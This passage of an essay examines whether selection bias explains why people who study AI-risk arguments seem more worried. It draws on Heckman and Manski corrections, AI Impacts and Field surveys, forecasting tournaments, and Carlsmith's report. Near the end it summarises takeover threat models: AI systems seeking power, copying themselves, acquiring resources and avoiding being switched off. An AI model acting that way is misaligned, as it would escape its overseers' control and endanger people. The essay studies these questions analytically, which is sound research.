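An outsider picks one of the 58 students at random and learns that the student is worried. The chance of that is 49/58 if the arguments are good and 42/58 if they are bad, so the likelihood ratio is 49/42, or about 1.17. If the outsider had given the arguments a 10% chance of being good, that should rise to 11.5%. But if the outsider picks one of the 18 initial doubters and learns that this one is now worried, the ratio is 9/2, and the 10% becomes 33%. The doubter's worry is much stronger evidence because of what the doubter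 thought beforehand, even though both students did the same reading and now hold the same opinion.

If the outsider knew the filter exactly, polling all 58 students would be much more informative than asking one at random, because it would be hard to explain 49 worried students if the arguments were bad. In practice the outsider has to guess the filter. Suppose that 49% of believers and 1% of doubters had taken up the subject, and that studying it had changed nobody's mind. There would again be 58 students, 49 of them worried. An outsider who finds this as plausible as the original filter combined with persuasive arguments learns nothing from the poll about which is true. The same would hold for a field a hundred times larger with the same proportions.

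The philosopher Alvin Goldman derives a general version of this in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H, and a second expert, Y, agrees. Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, Y's opinion adds nothing to X's. This holds whether that likelihood is 100% or 40%. Goldman's main example is a guru with slavish followers, but the same can happen when Y defers to nobody. A person who arrived worried, and whom no argument could have reassured, would have agreed with X whether X was right or wrong.

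Goldman also describes how a second opinion can add weight even when it depends partly on the first. Y might listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and find that they fail. Y's agreement then counts as further evidence because Y could have disagreed if H had been false. Believers and doubters can both meet this condition, so prior worry doesn't make someone's opinion worthless, but it does make it harder for an outsider to tell whether that person was open to the other answer.

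### Heckman's correction

Economists had the same problem when they studied women's wages. They could see what working women earned, but not what women who didn't work would have earned, and women decide whether to work partly based on the wage they expect. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the bias as the result of a missing variable, which a researcher could estimate and add to the regression.

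For AI risk, let Y be how worried a person would be after studying the arguments, which an outsider can observe only for those who did study them. In the model,

E(Y | the person studied) = Xβ + σλ(Zα).

Here Xβ is the worry predicted by a person's recorded characteristics, and Zα is a score for how likely someone like that is to take up the subject. The term λ is a known function that is large when studying was unlikely and close to zero when it was nearly certain. Someone who studied AI risk even though their age, job and friends made it unlikely probably had a strong reason that nobody recorded. The coefficient σ measures how strongly such unrecorded reasons are associated with worry. The researcher estimates everyone's chance of studying, calculates λ for each person who studied AI risk, and includes it in the regression that predicts worry. Xβ is then an estimate of how worried people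 would be if selection had played no part.

The first step requires data on people who did not study the question, so a poll of AI safety researchers isn't enough. The model also assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a particular distribution, usually the bell curve. Winship and Mare cite work on a simpler, related model which found that when this assumption is wrong and less than half of the sample is complete, the bias is almost always substantial. In the invented population, under 6% of people studied the question.

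In practice the method also needs something that affects whether people study but has no other connection with their opinion. In the wage example, having young children might keep a woman out of work without changing what an employer would offer her. It is hard to think of an equivalent in existing data on AI risk. Living in the Bay Area or having a friend in the field makes study more likely, but can also change a person's opinion directly. A lottery for places on a course would be suitable.

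Varying payment might help measure selection in who answers a survey, as opposed to who studies AI risk. Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than the usual $50 and estimating the effect. This would work only if payment changed who answers, and one of the survey's organisers said, in the thread Christiano took part in, that offering $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

Even with better data, Heckman's correction can go wrong. Winship and Mare, who conclude that it "is no panacea for selection problems", describe studies of job training that compared its estimates with the results of randomised experiments. The estimates were closer to the experimental results than those from ordinary regression, but they often still differed substantially and changed with the choice of variables in the selection equation.

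### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski took a more cautious approach in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989). Instead of modelling the people nobody observed, he asked what the data imply if those people could hold any opinion at all. Let w be the share of the population that studied the question, s the share of students who are worried, and q the share who would be worried if everybody studied. Then

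sw ≤ q ≤ sw + (1 − w).

The lower end of the range is the case where none of the people who did not study AI risk would have been worried if they had, and the upper end is the case where all of them would. The width of the range is 1 − w, the share of people who did not study it.

In the invented population, where w is 5.8%, the range for q is very wide. If study converts half the doubters, the true value of q is 55%, but the 49 worried students show only that it is between 4.9% and 99.1%. If study changes nobody, the true value is 10%, and the 40 worried students show only that it is between 4.0% and 98.2%. Both true values fall within both ranges.

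In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) applied the same reasoning to an American election poll with a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the estimate became 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Interviewing more people at the same response rate would not have narrowed that margin, because the opinions of those who didn't respond would still be unknown.

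Giving more weight to underrepresented groups also helps only if we assume that respondents have the same opinions as non-respondents of the same age, sex and so on. A field could have the right proportion of 30-year-old programmers and still contain mostly those who are worried about AI.

The range narrows if the researcher assumes something about the non-respondents. Dominitz and Manski show that if between 30% and 70% of them supported Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If they supported Trump at the same rate as respondents or up to ten points lower, it falls to 5.1 points.

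The same can be done for the invented population, where study converts half the doubters. A questionnaire given to all 1,000 people at the start would identify 60 believers who never studied. If study makes nobody less worried, these 60 can be added to the 49 worried people who did study, which raises the lower bound to 10.9%. If study would also convert between a quarter and a half of the 882 doubters who never studied, q is between 33% and 55%. For AI risk itself, nobody has such questionnaire results or knows how many people have studied the arguments. Even with both, a range of 33% to 55% would neither confirm nor rule out Trammell's prediction that most people chosen at random would remain unpersuaded.

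## What surveys show about thought, knowledge and concern

Surveys of AI researchers avoid part of the selection problem because the people who run them can choose whom to contact without knowing anyone's views on risk. AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. These researchers chose to work on AI, but few specialize in its dangers. Some have thought about those dangers much more than others, and if close study leads to concern, they should be more worried.

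### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. The team collected about 21,800 names from six publication venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 of the addresses failed, and 15% of the people at the remaining 18,459 responded.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It offered $50 for a survey that typically took 16 minutes. In an earlier trial with a small group, people offered the payment responded substantially more often than people offered nothing. But the emails linked to earlier surveys and listed some of the authors' affiliations, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the questions would include extinction.

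The survey asked all respondents to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Each respondent also received, at random, one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% for two of these questions and 10% for the third, which specified humans failing to control advanced AI.

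A 5% chance of something like extinction is serious by most standards. Seth Herd claims that nearly everyone who has studied the question puts the chance of disaster far above 10%. The survey figure is well below that, but most of the researchers surveyed had not studied the question. It is unclear how much of the 5% refers to extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.

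### Those who had thought more

The survey also asked how much thought people had given to "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". The five answers were "very little" (for example, not being able to remember thinking about it), "a little", "a moderate amount", "a lot" and "a great deal" (the subject had been a particular interest). Only 10.3% chose "a great deal".

People who had thought more gave higher estimates on the extinction questions, but they were no more pessimistic on the question about long-run outcomes. On the extinction questions, those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little or very little. On the long-run question, both groups gave a median of 5% to the extremely bad outcome, and the group that had thought more gave a higher median to the extremely good outcome, 15% against 10%.

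AI Impacts often cites the 5% figure among people who had thought little about the subject. It shows that enthusiasts are not responsible for the survey's headline result, which stays the same without them. The figure was 9% among people who had thought more, which shows that thought and concern go together to some extent. The two findings are consistent. In the town with the wiring class, residents who never attended might already see some danger in old wiring, while the graduates see more.

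The 5% figure is a problem for the argument from close study, though, because much of the concern among AI researchers exists without such study. Someone who has at most discussed the subject a few times didn't get that figure by examining the arguments in depth. It may come from the news, colleagues, general knowledge of AI, or a habit of choosing a small round number when unsure.

The gap could have a very small cause. On the most general extinction question, the median was 5%, but 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. Suppose those 47% were 1.15 times as likely as the others to have thought a lot about the subject, and thinking about it changed nobody's mind. The selection formula then implies that slightly more than half of those who had thought a lot would give at least 10%, so their median would be at least 10%. Because people answer in round numbers, a small change in the share giving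 10% or more can nearly double the median. Study could therefore also produce the gap by persuading only a few people.

"A lot" of thought is also a low bar, since the survey's example was having "thought enough to have my own views on the topic". Of the 1,113 people in the group that had thought more, at most about a quarter could have given the top answer, and even someone with a particular interest in the social effects of AI may not have read the case for catastrophe. The survey compares people who have an opinion with people who don't have much of one, which gives little evidence about those who have spent years on the question.

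The same appendix contains a more dramatic comparison, but it is unreliable because its percentages contradict the paper's medians. It reports that 71% of people who had thought more put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of people who had thought less. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, but the paper gives that median as 5%. The figures for extremely good outcomes have a similar problem, since the paper gives a median of 15% for those who had thought more but reports that only 41% of them answered above 10%.

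### Experience with the technology

Researchers with more years in their field were slightly less concerned about AI. Among all respondents, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. This share fell to 54% among those with at least five years in their current field, 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty. It showed no such steady trend with citations, at 59% among researchers with over 1,000 citations and 56% among those with over 10,000. Long experience may make people calmer, but researchers who entered AI twenty years ago also differ from newer ones in age, training and reasons for joining, which could explain the gap.

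When Grace's team asked AI researchers to what extent concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet researchers who presumably understood the research also gave substantial probabilities to disaster. Some respondents may have had different worries in mind, since the question about misunderstandings did not mention extinction.

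The survey also showed one argument to people who hadn't asked to see it. It summarised a concern of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked them to assess it. Of those who received the question, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. This is the closest the survey came to assigning people to examine an argument, but the summary was very short and nobody asked respondents for their opinion before they read it.

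### The people who did not answer

All of these results depend on the 15% who replied. A commenter, lilly, objected under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the post announcing the results, that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about risk, might not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently. The low response rate leaves a lot of room for this non-response bias. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, Manski's method gives a range of under 9% to about 94% for the share of researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

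AI Impacts replied to this kind of criticism in its FAQ, where Katja Grace distinguishes people who drop out from people who never start. Dropping out can't matter much, because about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace finds that the medians would still be 5% in the worst case, in which the least concerned 5% left early and another 5% skipped the second set of extinction questions.

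Another 492 people opened the survey but answered no questions. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even on the extreme assumption that all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving it at least 5% would fall only from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%.

The roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey matter far more. Grace's team looked up public information on 589 people who hadn't responded and compared them with 369 who had. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but researchers in industry and academia both gave a median 5% chance of extinction. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond. Respondents who had done their undergraduate degrees there gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those from North America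 and Europe, so the lower response rate in Asia probably made the overall results show less concern.

Nobody can look up opinions this way, so Grace relies mainly on respondents who had thought little about the subject. They are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on the survey out of concern about AI risk, and their median answer was also 5%. This is a convincing reply to the suspicion that worried people flooded the survey. Grace agrees that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and a few of them wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, which is a rough upper limit on the share who were safety researchers.

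The reply works less well against the opposite suspicion, that dismissive people stayed away. A researcher who finds the subject silly might ignore the email, and the participants' answers would not reveal it. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining their decision. Only twelve of the tens of thousands did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent effects they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

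Grace thinks such objectors could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though probably fewer, and that the effect would be small either way. A rough calculation also suggests a small effect. If a tenth of non-respondents declined to answer for this reason and would all have given less than 5%, while the rest would have answered as the respondents did, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%.

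A more general reluctance to respond could change the result more. The share of researchers who give at least 5% would drop to half if they were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, which isn't absurd. But the median would then be only a little below 5%, and no plausible amount of non-response bias would make the results consistent with AI researchers as a group seeing no danger.

The results could also be biased if people recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and MIRI, and each combination got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. This was not a careful experiment, since other details of the emails also varied. The 2016 survey, conducted when few people had heard of AI Impacts, produced the same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes.

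### Other samples

Estimates of AI risk can be much higher when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) describes a survey that asked the event's audience nearly the same extinction question as AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

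The difference existed before the event started, so the event can't have caused it. Self-selection is one likely reason, but the Harvard survey also came more than two years later, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and added the word "unimpeded" to the question. Some of the audience had surely read about AI risk already, so their answers don't show what they would have thought without any study. Still, an interested audience can be far more worried than the profession that builds the technology. Established specialists, such as the 59 AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, have been through even more selection, because they were also hired and decided to stay.

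Surveys of researchers also vary, though much less. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which 524 of 2,652 researchers responded and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%. That response rate, about 20%, was a little higher than AI Impacts achieved in 2023. AI Impacts' 2016 survey also had a somewhat higher response rate than its 2023 one, but its median was 5%, so the 2% figure is only weak evidence that surveys with higher response rates bring in less worried people.

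Survey questions worded differently bring out different attitudes. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, which Grace and colleagues also cite, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. A person could consistently be optimistic about AI and still agree that it could plausibly cause a catastrophe, if they thought one was unlikely.

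O'Donovan and colleagues more recently surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers, more to study attitudes than to collect predictions. AI Impacts points out that the response rate was 4%, and that the organisers appear to have excluded 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts has an interest in this comparison, but a larger sample doesn't make up for a lower response rate if the people who answer have unusual opinions. A survey like this is more useful for showing the range of views among researchers than for measuring exactly how many hold each one.

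AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the organisation's next survey, the 2024 round. Its subtitle describes researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

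That looks like a large change since 2023, when Grace's team asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. In that survey, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. Opinion may well have moved because AI has changed so much, but the two questions differ, and the groups who answered them may differ too. People can also want a slower pace because they worry about jobs or misinformation, without believing that extinction is likely.

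### Field's test of knowledge

Asking people how much they have thought about a subject is a poor way to find out what they know. Severin Field's survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning used a better method, asking how familiar they were with particular ideas.

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 PhD students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. About 10% responded. Field also sent the survey to safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the project. They made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

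| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (aiming AI at what humanity would want if wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Machine-learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
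| Markov random fields | 41% |

Field chose terms that ranged from common to specialised, so the table doesn't measure ignorance in absolute terms. Still, many people who had published on machine learning did not know the standard vocabulary of the argument for catastrophe. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Most of these researchers who call the risk exaggerated have probably not examined the argument for it.

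People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree somewhat less that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in agreement. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly −0.40 to −0.05.

Knowledge was also associated with particular beliefs about how AI would behave. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. These beliefs are close to the content of the arguments, so one would expect studying the arguments to affect them.

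Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit selection, which is especially hard to dismiss with so few safety researchers in the sample. They were only 9% of respondents, at most about ten people. Their average ratings all match multiples of one-seventh, after rounding, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

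These few people held very different opinions from the rest. On a scale where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement, they averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. They were also much more familiar with the safety concepts. A small group that differs from everyone else on two measures can create a correlation between them by itself, of about

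r = p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂,

where p is the group's share of the sample, and d₁ and d₂ are its differences from everyone else on the two measures, in standard deviations of the whole sample. Here p is 0.093 and the difference in opinion is about −1.45. If the safety researchers were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is an invented figure but not a large one for people on a safety fellowship, r would be −0.18.

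That is most of the correlation Field found, and it would appear even if familiarity and opinion were unrelated among the other respondents. People who join a safety fellowship are likely to be worried beforehand and to learn the vocabulary there. To rule out this explanation, Field would need to recalculate the correlation without the safety researchers.

Concern also didn't require much knowledge. Although 63% of the sample hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what the term means. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People can reach these opinions through films, newspapers or their own reasoning, none of which a vocabulary test would measure.

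### Five minutes of reading

Field's survey also contained a small randomised experiment. The survey software assigned each respondent one of four short texts, so prior interest in AI risk didn't affect who received which. Three were warnings: Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, a control, was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which didn't discuss existential risk. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading.

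Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had an effect. Readers found Russell's warning the most convincing. Some respondents objected strongly to the texts, and one wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

Random assignment is the right way to remove entry selection, but this test could have detected only a large effect. Just 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. If ratings before and after reading correlate at 0.8, and the three warnings are pooled and compared with the control, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about half a point on the five-point scale. That is equivalent to half the readers moving a full step because of a text that took less than five minutes to read.

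The 24 people who didn't get that far may also have skewed the result. Someone irritated by a warning about AI may be more likely to close the survey, which would make those who remained look more receptive than the whole group. This would be exit selection on a very small scale. Field also didn't measure again later, so the survey can't show whether any change lasted.

Field interprets the result as a sign that people hold stable worldviews and resist changing them. That is possible, but a short passage is a weak test of an argument with several disputed steps. Someone who needs weeks to work through the objections would show no effect, while someone briefly alarmed by a good story might show one that soon fades. The result is evidence against the idea that reading one well-known warning quickly converts most researchers, but it doesn't show what months of study would do.

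### Where a correlation can come from

Both AI Impacts and Field found modest links between concern and thought or knowledge. Studying the arguments could have made people more worried, or worry could have led them to study. Grace and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they add that more thought presumably improves predictions. Something else could also produce both. For example, a researcher who shares an office with someone from AI safety may pick up the vocabulary and the worry from them, without either one leading to the other.

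Self-reports can also create a link between thought and concern. The AI Impacts respondents rated how much thought they had given the subject, and nobody checked their answers. Among people who have read the same three articles, those who have just given a high probability of human extinction may feel that they must have thought about it a lot, while those who gave a low one may feel that they never paid it much attention.

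Because of these possibilities, neither the gap between 5% and 9% nor the correlation of −0.23 measures the size of the study effect. The real effect could be smaller or, as in the invented population of 1,000, larger. If unusually sceptical people had studied AI risk in order to refute it, selection would hide some of the effect of good arguments.

Better-informed researchers are no less concerned about AI on these measures, which makes it harder to defend the popular view that concern comes mostly from ignorance and that learning the arguments usually relieves it. That view could still be true if worried researchers were so much more likely to study the subject that they outnumber those whom study reassured. But selection would then have to reverse the apparent effect of study, not just exaggerate it.

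AI Impacts may already be in contact with people who could help separate these explanations. Grace and colleagues note that many researchers took the earlier surveys, and some presumably answered a later one too. If they agreed to have their answers linked across years, the team could see whether those who began to think more about the subject had been unusually worried beforehand, and whether their estimates rose afterwards. News about AI would affect everyone's answers in the meantime, so the comparison would have to include researchers whose interest hadn't changed.

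## Forecasters and analysts who were asked to examine the question

Paying people to examine the case for catastrophe and recording what they conclude is a more direct approach than a survey. Ideally, the participants would be assigned the question rather than choose it themselves. Several projects since 2022 have come fairly close to this, but none drew its participants at random, and the organisers of one picked people for the opinions they already held.

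### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which it paid 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to estimate the chances of various disasters and try to persuade one another. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 4.75% among a small group of experts on existential risk in general. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Individual answers varied enormously, and the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero.

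The experts chose to join the tournament, just as people choose to work in the field. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote to academic labs, companies and think tanks, asked its contacts to pass the invitation on, and advertised on the EA Forum for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally". About 500 people applied, and analysts sorted them by their publications and work history. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, called the result "in many ways a convenience sample" in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. A reader's comment on the post that released the results, the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.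 The experts' higher estimates may therefore come from expertise, or from belonging to a community where worry about AI is common.

The superforecasters are closer to assigned examiners, because the Institute approached them for their record of predicting things like elections, protests and the price of gold. But they were free to decline, and three told Karger they did so because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks. The 0.38% estimate is too high for superforecasters as a whole if many others declined for the same reason, and too low if the most worried forecasters had already left for jobs in AI safety.

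The EA Forum advertisement offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. The Institute also reserved money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, when it could check the short-range forecasts. Because a bonus for being right about 2100 would come too late to be a useful incentive, participants answering the long-range questions also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more if they predicted well. But the headline medians come from a separate question about what participants themselves believed, which carried no reward for accuracy.

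Each question came with background reading that included earlier estimates. The reading on AI extinction listed seven, four of which were exactly 5%. So participants who had never considered the question knew what answer would seem respectable before they gave their own.

### Four months of argument

Participants first gave estimates in private. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and finally reviewed other teams' conclusions. The superforecasters' median private estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.5%, and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, these medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%.

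The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, and the ratio fell from twelve to one to eight to one. The gap narrowed because the experts lowered their estimate, while the superforecasters also became slightly less worried. If examining the arguments made people more concerned, we would expect the superforecasters' estimate to have risen.

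The fall in the experts' estimates may not mean much either. About 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and Karger thought this made it much harder to measure changes of mind. He also thought that news about AI safety during those months might have reassured some people. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

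Their explanation is that people search for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will come soon enough to prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme predictions about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants would be. This fits the explanation, although people who had correctly seen a distant danger might also make ordinary predictions about the near future. If sceptics search for confirmation too, their failure to be persuaded is weaker evidence against the arguments.

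Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers also tended to give lower estimates of risk, which some readers took as a reason to trust the lower figures. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a fairly small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

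### How closely they looked

Three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks is 36 to 48 hours. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. An equal split of the minimum time would have given each question 37 to 49 minutes. Many participants surely spent more time on AI extinction than on, say, the cost of hydrogen, but few can have examined the case for catastrophe the way people who work on it do.

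McCluskey found that many superforecasters regarded recent progress in AI as the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant recalled a teammate who said that humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world, and a third remembered someone who estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. Some participants also doubted that everyone the organisers counted as a superforecaster deserved the title.

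Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He added that critics can always say participants should have spent longer, and that earlier studies had got less engagement from similar participants. This is a fair defence of the tournament as a survey of informed opinion, but the tournament was a weak test of the effect of close study because most participants had little time to study any one subject closely.

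### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

The Institute's next project dealt with this problem by covering only AI. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that 22 people took part. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and discussed their disagreements online and in video calls.

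The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to arguments they had heard during the project.

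Karger concluded that lack of engagement doesn't explain the disagreement, because by the end people largely understood each other's arguments. He saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have led them to agree. But nobody has tried 1,000 hours, and a specialist who has worked on AI risk for a year has spent more than that.

This is the best evidence so far against the claim that people who think seriously about AI risk become pessimistic. Several capable people were paid to think about it for two working weeks, understood the opposing case, and still put the danger at about one in a thousand. But it doesn't show how common such people are. The organisers wanted two groups that disagreed, so someone who was open to the worried side's arguments and had already raised their estimate to 3% or 4% would not have fitted in either group. The sceptics were selected for their doubts, which makes it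 less surprising that they didn't change their minds. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the journal version, presents the project as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap, because both sides expected similar news over those seven years. One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that this would raise their estimate of the risk about tenfold, to 1%. They put the chance of that finding at around 1%, so they didn't expect to change their minds.

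The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, and few people have much practice forecasting that far ahead. Still, someone who gives a 30% chance of something this bad isn't dismissing the worry. Much of the disagreement was about when the danger would arrive.

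### The premises of Carlsmith's report

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most detailed versions of the argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which divides it into six premises about what will happen by 2070. In outline, they are:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
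3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause enormous damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each percentage is Carlsmith's own and assumes that the earlier premises hold. Multiplied together, they come to about 5%.

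Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had some of them review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each premise. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes the results. The forecasters differed from him most clearly on the last three premises. Their median estimates were 25% for enormous damage, 5% for humanity losing power, 40% for that loss being an existential catastrophe, and 1% for the whole argument.

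This project avoids two weaknesses of the tournament. The forecasters were given a complete statement of the argument, written by someone who believes it deserves serious concern, and they had to say where they thought it failed. They disagreed most with premise 5, for which Carlsmith's probability was eight times theirs. They found it easier to imagine AI systems doing great damage than people failing to stop them. That premise is a reasonable place to start for an outsider who wants to judge the argument without spending years on it.

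The 1% estimate is less solid than the premises behind it. Substituting the forecasters' three medians for Carlsmith's estimates in his calculation gives about 0.1%, a tenth of their estimate for the argument as a whole. The two figures can differ without any mistake, because the medians of a group's answers to separate questions need not multiply to its median answer for the whole. But the group's apparent level of worry depends on whether one uses its overall estimate or calculates one from its answers about the parts. The forecasters also put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 40%, and the chance that it would then escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, over a longer period.

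The comparison shows how far the forecasters' estimates were from Carlsmith's after they read his report, but not how much the report changed their estimates, because it doesn't include the ones they held beforehand. Carlsmith did not move heavily toward their estimates, and his own had risen to more than 10% since the original report.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Analysts at RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked whether an AI that was trying to exterminate humanity could succeed, but gave no probability. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the 2025 study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are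 too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed.

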